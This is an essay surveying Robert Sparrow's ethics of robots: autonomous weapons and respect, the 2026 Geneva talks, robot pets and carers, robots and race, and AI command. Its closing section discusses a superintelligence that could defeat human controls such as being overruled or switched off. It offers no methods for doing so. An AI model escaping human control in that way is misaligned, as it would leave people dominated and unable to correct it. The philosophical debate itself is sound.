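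Arkin has also suggested that an operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in, and other writers would have the robot ask for instructions when its programming cannot resolve a case. Sparrow answers that this gives up much of the speed and independence that made autonomy attractive. He adds that noticing a hard moral question takes the same kind of judgement as answering it, so if we cannot trust a machine to answer such questions, we cannot trust it to notice them. This seems too strong. A new recruit often knows that he should ask his sergeant without knowing what the sergeant will say. A cautious machine could also ask for help when it was unsure, although it would not ask when it was confident but wrong.

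### Two civilians or three

Arkin can grant all these difficulties and still argue that a robot only has to do better than soldiers. He has studied the attitudes and behaviour of American troops in Iraq, and he convinces Sparrow that soldiers often behave badly. If robots would kill fewer civilians, it is hard to see why we should insist on using soldiers.

Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers in similar circumstances typically kill three. Because innocent lives are at stake, the standard is perfection, and people can meet it in the sense that every soldier could refrain from deliberately attacking civilians. Sparrow argues that if we send a machine that we cannot reasonably expect to obey the rules, we can defend the choice only by saying that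 nothing matters except the number of dead.

The example is less damaging to Arkin than it looks, because it is about people who kill deliberately or negligently, while Arkin is comparing two forces that a commander might send. The commander knows from experience that some soldiers will kill people they should not. If he expects three civilians to die wrongfully if he sends soldiers and two if he sends robots, the fact that the soldiers could have behaved perfectly does not help the third civilian. One does not have to be a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, to care about this. Simpson and Müller reached a similar condition by asking what risks an army can fairly impose on each civilian. Sparrow is right, though, that a low error rate does not excuse a particular killing that somebody could have prevented.

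Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the wishes of civilians. Brian Williams, who has written a history of the CIA's drone campaign, argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that consent given under threat is hardly consent. The attacker is in effect telling people who may have done nothing to cause the war that it will risk their lives with robots or else threaten them with soldiers. Their preference for robots cannot justify the war, but it would be odd for an army that is going to attack anyway to ignore it.

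### Submarines, tanks and people who give up

Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might be accurate in some kinds of fighting, perhaps more accurate than people. There are few civilians underwater, so a weapon that hunts submarines is unlikely to hit any. Aircraft, air defences and artillery are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian objects, and tanks have distinctive shapes and radar and infrared signatures. If commanders confined a weapon to such targets within a marked-out area, they could greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks. He concludes that autonomous weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate", although some of their opponents had claimed they were.

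Weapons have since moved in this direction. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* quotes journalist Katrina Manson's report that the United States has an aerial drone that, once activated, can pick out and fire at a moving target at sea.

Recognising surrender remains difficult even there. A computer might learn to recognise a white flag, or armies might agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons", which would suit ships and vehicles better than individuals. Neither would protect a soldier who lies unconscious away from his comrades and looks much like one waiting in ambush. People also confuse the two, but they can often tell the difference from the context and from what they expect others to do.

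In "Twenty Seconds to Comply" (2015), Sparrow asked whether an army may use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. His answer depends on how long the targets have to surrender between launch and impact. If they have only a brief chance, the weapon's inability does not rule out using it, since an ordinary shell in flight cannot respond to a surrender either. The problem grows with the length of the mission, because people below a munition that circles for hours cannot surrender to it even though they have plenty of time.

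In "When Robots Rule the Waves?" (2016), Sparrow and the military ethicist George Lucas found that many of the ethical questions about naval robots depend on whether an armed uncrewed craft is a vessel or a weapon. For example, navies expect a warship, but not a torpedo, to pick up shipwrecked sailors after a battle when it can. A robot that patrols for months and chooses its own targets acts like a warship, but it may have nowhere to put survivors.

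### Killing someone as a person

If a robot in the right waters could attack only lawful targets, critics need another reason to object to it. Sparrow looks for one in Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972), which argues that there are limits to what we may do even to an enemy because we must treat him as a person. Whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that he could recognise himself as its object. Hostile acts can meet this requirement. A soldier who shoots at a man because the man is fighting is responding to something about him, and by asking whether the man is a combatant, the soldier acknowledges that he might have had a right not to be shot.

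Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon itself does the killing, nobody stands in this relation to the victim. No human being has decided that this particular person should die, and a machine cannot acknowledge that person's humanity. However accurate the weapon is, the killing lacks the respect that distinguishes killing in war from slaughter. Sparrow believes this thought is behind much of the public unease about killer robots.

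However, he points out that it treats the robot as the killer, which is doubtful for any machine that is not a moral agent. We could equally regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill. The officer does not know exactly who will die, but nor does someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim's identity is not even settled. If respect is possible with these weapons, it seems possible with a robot.

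Sparrow leaves some room for a middle position. The more a manufacturer praises a weapon's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out an officer's intention. But the strong version of his argument fails for the planned weapons that he conceded probably have no agency.

### What the use of a robot expresses

Sparrow's fallback argument is that an officer can show disrespect through the choice of means. Nagel allowed that what counts as respect is partly conventional, and Sparrow draws a comparison with the mutilation of corpses. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him as a human being, even though it causes him no suffering and has no effect on whether he should have died. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to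 revision. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin. If so, the officer does stand in a relation to the victim, a disrespectful one.

Defenders of autonomous weapons object that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow answers that the officer launches the robot, not the missile. If we regard the robot as the officer's means of killing, we have to judge the robot as a whole.

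He concludes that states should treat autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, means of war that are evil in themselves. He admits that it is strange to create such a category by treaty, since its members are supposed to be wrong before any law forbids them. But people once accepted chemical weapons, and came to regard them as evil only after long argument. His view also implies that there is no need for the wait-and-see approach that some opponents of a ban propose, because the wrong lies in using the weapons, not in their effects.

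The comparison with corpses shows that what an act expresses can make it wrong, but not how much weight this should have. Mutilating a body serves hardly any purpose except insult, so an army loses almost nothing when it is forbidden, but banning an accurate weapon might lead to more civilian deaths.

In their 2016 response to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that the difference he sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory" and so cannot support a moral distinction. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and robots would be expected to kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

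Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves but rejects the usual arguments for it. He rejects the argument that such weapons can never comply with distinction and proportionality, because soldiers can fence off and mark a minefield, and because a weapon that could not comply would already be unlawful, making a separate category of evil weapons redundant. He also rejects the argument that these weapons cause exceptional suffering, because many weapons we accept do too. In a note he concedes that only the most hardline moralist would refuse to use a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He suggests it is better to say that using an evil weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

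This allows him to agree with Jenkins and Purves about the numbers and still object to the robots. It also weakens his conclusion, because a commander can reasonably accept a tragedy to prevent a worse one. The case for a complete ban then needs other grounds too, such as the danger that robots would make war easier.

A later objection is that respect for persons is different from respect for public opinion. On this view, the widespread revulsion at killer robots gives us only a weak reason to avoid them, and more direct concerns for humanity or dignity often override it. Sparrow could reply that he is not asking generals to follow public opinion. On his account, convention settles what counts as respecting a person, much as it settles which gestures are insults. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on whose conventions we consult. An insult needs an audience that understands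 it, so the attitudes of the people under attack would seem to matter more than those of voters in the country that sends the robots.

Conventions also change, and Sparrow acknowledges that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery and submarines. His argument would then no longer hold. He thought it more likely that familiarity would make people angrier, since they have reasons to maintain the distinction between "us" and "them".

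He has since revisited the paper in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle is "From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations". It appears to belong to a series that Ethics & International Affairs commissioned for its fortieth volume, in 2026, in which scholars use their earlier articles, among the journal's most cited, to consider what has changed. The move from weapons to operations matters for the 2016 argument because, if software also plans the attack, it becomes harder to find an officer whose intention the weapon carries out.

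### Public conscience

Opponents of the weapons have tried to give public revulsion legal force through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under the clause, where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Human Rights Watch invoked it in 2012. Sparrow mentioned it in *Robots and respect* as a possible legal basis for a ban, and in 2017 he used the idea of public conscience to support one.

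Surveys partly support Sparrow's case. His evidence in 2016 was a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, which found high levels of hostility among Americans to letting robots kill people. In a 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. But Michael Horowitz objected in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that earlier surveys had asked about the weapons without context. In his experiments, Americans became more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. He thought it premature to conclude that the weapons violate the Martens Clause.

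Horowitz's results make it hard to read a majority in a poll as a settled judgement of conscience. Conscience presumably involves some willingness to stick to a principle when doing so has serious drawbacks, and the respondents' opposition weakened when they heard about those drawbacks. The results do not show that people see nothing wrong with the weapons, however. Someone may think it is disrespectful for a robot to kill someone and still prefer that to the death of a soldier from her own town.

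### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified it. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty.

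The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called for them to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but did not specify whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected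 both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed only to draw up an instrument by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. China's position is less clear than Russia's. According to CIGI, the Chinese government has expressed on-and-off support for some type of international ban while its armed forces automate rapidly.

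Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop the leading producers from building them. If Sparrow is right about the role of social convention, it might still help entrench the view that killing by robot is disrespectful, provided enough states sign before the weapons become familiar.

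## Robots as carers, companions and masters

Sparrow argued in his work on robot pets that a machine cannot care about the person it comforts. He later objected, on similar grounds, that killer robots cannot respect the people they kill.

### False care

*The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) discusses Sony's AIBO, a plastic robot dog that could recognise its name, express six "emotions" and appear to grow up. Sony had sold about 90,000 of them, and promised "a friend for life" in its promotional material. Sparrow suspected that most buyers just wanted a clever gadget, and he did not mind that, but he objected to the idea, popular with roboticists and journalists, that such machines could be companions for lonely old people.

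Sparrow expects some people to become fond of robot dogs, and perhaps even to love them. But a real dog is company because it has experiences and can share them with us. It needs food and walks, so its owner can be kind to it or neglect it, and it can be loyal in return. A robot dog experiences nothing and can only imitate loyalty. Some owners may enjoy the imitation anyway, but Sparrow argues that we value affection for the relationships it comes from, and that a relationship with an inanimate object is worthless. He also argues that nobody could love a robot as people love dogs without believing, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back. The comfort a robot dog gives therefore depends on self-deception, which violates a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately.

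Sparrow thinks that an owner who deceives herself in this way is more foolish than wicked, but that the designers act unethically if they intend her to make this mistake or can foresee that she will. He compares robot pets to a virtual-reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents that they are dancing and skiing, while they lie in a drab room with hardly any visitors. Few of us would accept this as an answer to their loneliness, even if they agreed to it. The comparison is rather unfair, though, because the machine replaces a whole life, while a robot dog may fill only part of an afternoon.

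*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow 2006) extends the argument to nursing and housework. Linda Sparrow, the co-author, was an aged-care consultant, and much of the paper is about how care homes work. Staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. Losing even a cleaner matters, because cleaning staff provide much of some residents' human contact. Older Australians who lived alone already spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves.

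The Sparrows also deny that a robot could really care for anyone, however well it did the chores. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put a chair and the cleaner moves it, another person has treated her wishes as important. A robot could move the chair but could not give her that recognition, which the Sparrows consider essential to self-respect. They add that some of what we expect from a carer makes sense only between creatures with frail bodies.

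One might reply that comfort is good whatever its source. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *How should we treat pet robots?*, list self-deception among the dangers of robot pets but still advise people to enjoy the happiness these pets bring. The New Atlantis, an American journal, describes videos in which nursing-home residents, including some with advanced Alzheimer's, take comfort in talking and singing to Paro, a robot baby seal.

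Trials are better evidence than videos, which may show only the good moments. In 2017 the Australian nursing researcher Wendy Moyle and her colleagues reported a trial with 415 dementia patients in 28 care homes. Some homes offered sessions with Paro, some offered the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued their usual care. Paro improved residents' mood and reduced their agitation more than usual care did, at least on some measures. It held their attention better than the switched-off seal but otherwise did no better. The comfort was real but modest, and much of it may not have depended on the robotics, in which case Paro was comforting patients much as a soft toy would, and few people would think it wrong for a nurse to give a patient a soft toy.

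Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, disputes the claim about self-deception. He compares our feelings for robot pets to our feelings for fictional characters. A reader can weep over the death of a character without believing, even subconsciously, that she ever lived. This seems right for many owners. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes people who know a robot dog is not a dog, and like the idea because it needs no food or exercise and will not die. Owners also don't always lose interest. The Sparrows suspected that many AIBOs lay abandoned in cupboards, but Vivatropolis reports that some owners played with theirs for about an hour on a typical day.

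Rodogno is more worried that artificial companions could make us lose valuable forms of life, and this is a better argument for Sparrow too. In "Robots in Aged Care" (2016), Sparrow appeals to objective elements of welfare, which make a life go better whether or not they make us happier. He includes respect and recognition among them, and thinks robots can provide neither. A resident whom robots wash, feed and entertain might therefore be contented and still lack something important. This is a strong reason to object if a manager buys a robot seal and cuts the staff, but no reason to take the seal away from someone who has plenty of visitors. The Sparrows propose asking older people, through a deliberative process, whether they want such robots. That seems a good test, though the Sparrows' objections would be harder to defend if the answer were yes.

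All of this assumes that robots feel nothing. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott suggests that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities may turn out over time to have no basis. Sparrow accepted in 2002 that his argument would no longer apply if somebody built a robot with a real personality, and that there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending it.

Sparrow has similar doubts about AI in medicine. The cardiologist Eric Topol predicted in *Deep Medicine* that AI would give doctors more time to talk to their patients. In "High Hopes for 'Deep Medicine'?" (2020), Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley reply that Topol overlooks the economics of health care, since a hospital that saves ten minutes of a doctor's time may use it to book another patient.

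In 2025 Sparrow published papers with Gene Flenady, also of Monash, arguing that generative AI systems are neither collaborators nor tutors. In *On not being a robot*, they argue that people become rational agents by having their judgements assessed by others who "stand behind" their own claims, and that a machine cannot stand behind its claims because it is not a moral agent. A student could still learn French verbs from a chatbot, as she could from a textbook, but on this view the chatbot would not be her teacher.

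### What robots represent

Some of Sparrow's objections concern what a robot represents, regardless of what it can feel or do. In "Robots, Rape, and Representation" (2017), he considers a realistic female robot that can explicitly refuse sex, so that its owner can act out a rape. Sparrow argues that the act represents the rape of a woman, even though the robot has no will to override and so is not a victim. He also argues that designing a robot for this purpose is unethical. The representation expresses disrespect for women, may lead to more real rapes, and shows a serious defect in the user's character. He thinks a robot that cannot refuse might be a problem too, depending on what sex with it represents.

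A defender of these robots could reply that novels and films also represent rape, and that consenting adults sometimes act it out. The best answer is that a film can condemn what it shows and a consenting partner can stop the game, whereas the robot's owner enjoys pretending to override a refusal he has paid for. Sparrow's prediction about real rapes is weaker and, unlike his argument about character, needs evidence, because somebody could as easily predict that the robots would provide an outlet.

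Sparrow returned to the subject of character in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* (2020), where he argues that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness". Cruelty to a robot may reveal something bad about a person even if it never makes them crueller to people or animals. Yet Sparrow sees no reason to praise "kindness" to a robot, and he admits that this asymmetry is puzzling at first sight. His explanation appeals to self-deception. Cruel people often ignore the reality of whoever they are hurting, so a person can be vicious towards a robot while ignoring the fact that it cannot suffer. Virtue requires us to see a situation as it is, which includes recognising that kindness cannot do a robot any good.

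This works better for actions than for character. Suppose a man enjoys imagining that his robot is in pain, and a girl imagines that hers is cold and covers it with a blanket. If we can learn something about the man's character from his fantasy, we can presumably learn something about the girl's in the same way, even though the blanket helps nobody. Sparrow himself allowed in 2002 that we might perhaps admire someone's patience with a robot for what it showed about her.

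Robots may also represent races. Sparrow co-wrote "Robots and Racism" (2018), a study led by Christoph Bartneck that adapted a well-known test of "shooter bias". In the original test, people see pictures of Black and white men, some of them armed, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. The researchers added pictures of humanoid robots coloured to look Black or white. Reaction times showed a bias against the Black robots as well as against Black people. Participants were also willing to say what race a robot was, and they largely agreed.

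In "Robotics Has a Race Problem" (2019), Sparrow argues that people will probably see most social robots as White because the robots have white surfaces, and may accuse their designers of racism. But if designers make robots that people see as Black, Brown or Asian, they risk representing people of those races as slaves. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. He thinks designers might avoid both problems only by building robots to which nobody attributes a race, which would mean rethinking the whole project of making robots social.

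One could object that refrigerators are white too, and that a game about shooting Black and white men primes people to think about race. Bartneck and other colleagues tested the priming explanation the following year. They found that priming did not explain the bias, but that the bias disappeared when they added robots of a third colour. The dilemma may therefore be less rigid than Sparrow suggests, since a manufacturer could sell robots in many colours. But his worry about slavery would remain, because all the robots would still be servants.

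### Command

Sparrow has also considered machines that give people orders. Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, recommends "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines as the human head of a centaur directs its horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct the people in many teams, making them more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. They argue that AI is already better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work. A computer can combine data from drones and satellites to identify and rank targets, but armies still need people to load guns, clear buildings and cross mud.

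Sparrow and Henschke's civilian example is an Amazon warehouse. The software stores goods wherever it saves the most time, instead of giving each product a fixed place, so workers could not find anything without instructions from their handheld devices. Soldiers might gradually become dependent on software in a similar way. The US Army has been developing a headset that displays tactical information, and has asked companies for AI that could detect targets and help plan missions. If the headset marks someone as a threat using information the soldier cannot see, the soldier would often be reckless to ignore the warning. Sparrow and Henschke predict that such advice will eventually have the force of an order.

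They find this troubling but hard to condemn. It seems wrong for a machine to send people to their deaths, because a machine cannot respect them or give them reasons. But human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and do not always explain themselves. If minotaurs win battles and keep more soldiers alive, armies will have strong moral reasons to adopt them. They still feel that putting people under a machine's command suggests that machines are more important than people, or at least better. They also suspect that the law, if not morality, will make a human further up the chain responsible for the machine's decisions. In 2007 Sparrow argued that this might be unfair.

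One could object that a human still commands the machine. Sparrow and Henschke accept that the same team can look like a minotaur or a centaur depending on where we draw its boundary. If a colonel uses AI to direct a squad, we can plausibly say that he is in command and the AI is an elaborate radio only if he can understand and change the plan. If he has no time to question it, he is like the fighter pilot in "Killer Robots" who approves a strike based on a computer's icons.

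In "When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots" (2017), Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for other road users, they argue, the law should forbid people to drive. A human driver would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, because he or she would impose a risk on others that letting the car drive would avoid.

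Here Sparrow settles the matter by comparing risks, which he refused to do when Arkin compared robots with soldiers. The cases differ in that weapons, unlike cars, are meant to hit people. But a civilian killed by a missile by mistake is in much the same position as a pedestrian, and it is less clear why the comparison of risks should count for the pedestrian but not for the civilian.

Sparrow's most general argument about command concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might "keep us as pets". Many writers have since asked how to make the machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument, which Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, also sets out in steps,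 runs roughly as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. We are not free if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in our choices, even if they never use it.
3. A superintelligent AI would have this power over us, however friendly it was.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second premise comes from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. He considers power arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot make whoever holds it act in their interests as they see them. A benevolent dictator may only ever help his subjects, but they depend on his continuing to want to. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence, and would try to please it as dogs try to please us.

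Sparrow's argument would fail if people could reliably overrule the AI or switch it off, because its third premise would then be false. He agrees that a government's power is compatible with freedom when it must justify itself to citizens who can overthrow it. But the writers he is answering want a friendly AI because they expect a superintelligence to defeat such controls. His argument therefore works well against them and much less well against anyone who thinks the controls would hold. Even if they did hold, whoever controlled the switch might dominate everyone else. Sparrow notes that organisations funding work on friendly AI already have a great deal of power over the people who use their products.

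Designers might instead make the AI incapable of wanting to harm us. Sparrow doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence, or that the result would be a genuine agent. He adds that fixing its goals would be dangerous if its idea of our interests came to differ from ours. Luck replies that most of us could not form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents.

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument also implies that we should not want God to exist, since God, as many philosophers conceive of him, would have unchecked power over us too. Luck prefers to give up the argument's first premise. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries, and says it would be better if a friendly AI could stop us. In his view, we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to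 interfere for the right reasons.

The example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. Sparrow can accept that, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. But the example does not show that we would still be free. Luck's proposal also depends on the AI having the right reasons, and he is not particularly confident that it would.

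Sparrow has been cautious about whether any of this will happen. His 2020 review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, begins with how bad people are at thinking about risk, especially small risks of disaster. In the 2023 paper he says he struggles to form an opinion about superintelligence, and asks in a note why nobody worries about genetically modified super-intelligent tapirs. By September 2026, when Jacobin interviewed him, AI industry whistleblowers and politicians such as Bernie Sanders were warning of an AI-driven apocalypse. In 2023 he had advised anyone who believed such warnings to reconsider whether to do the research at all, because working on how to make its product friendly was "a distraction".
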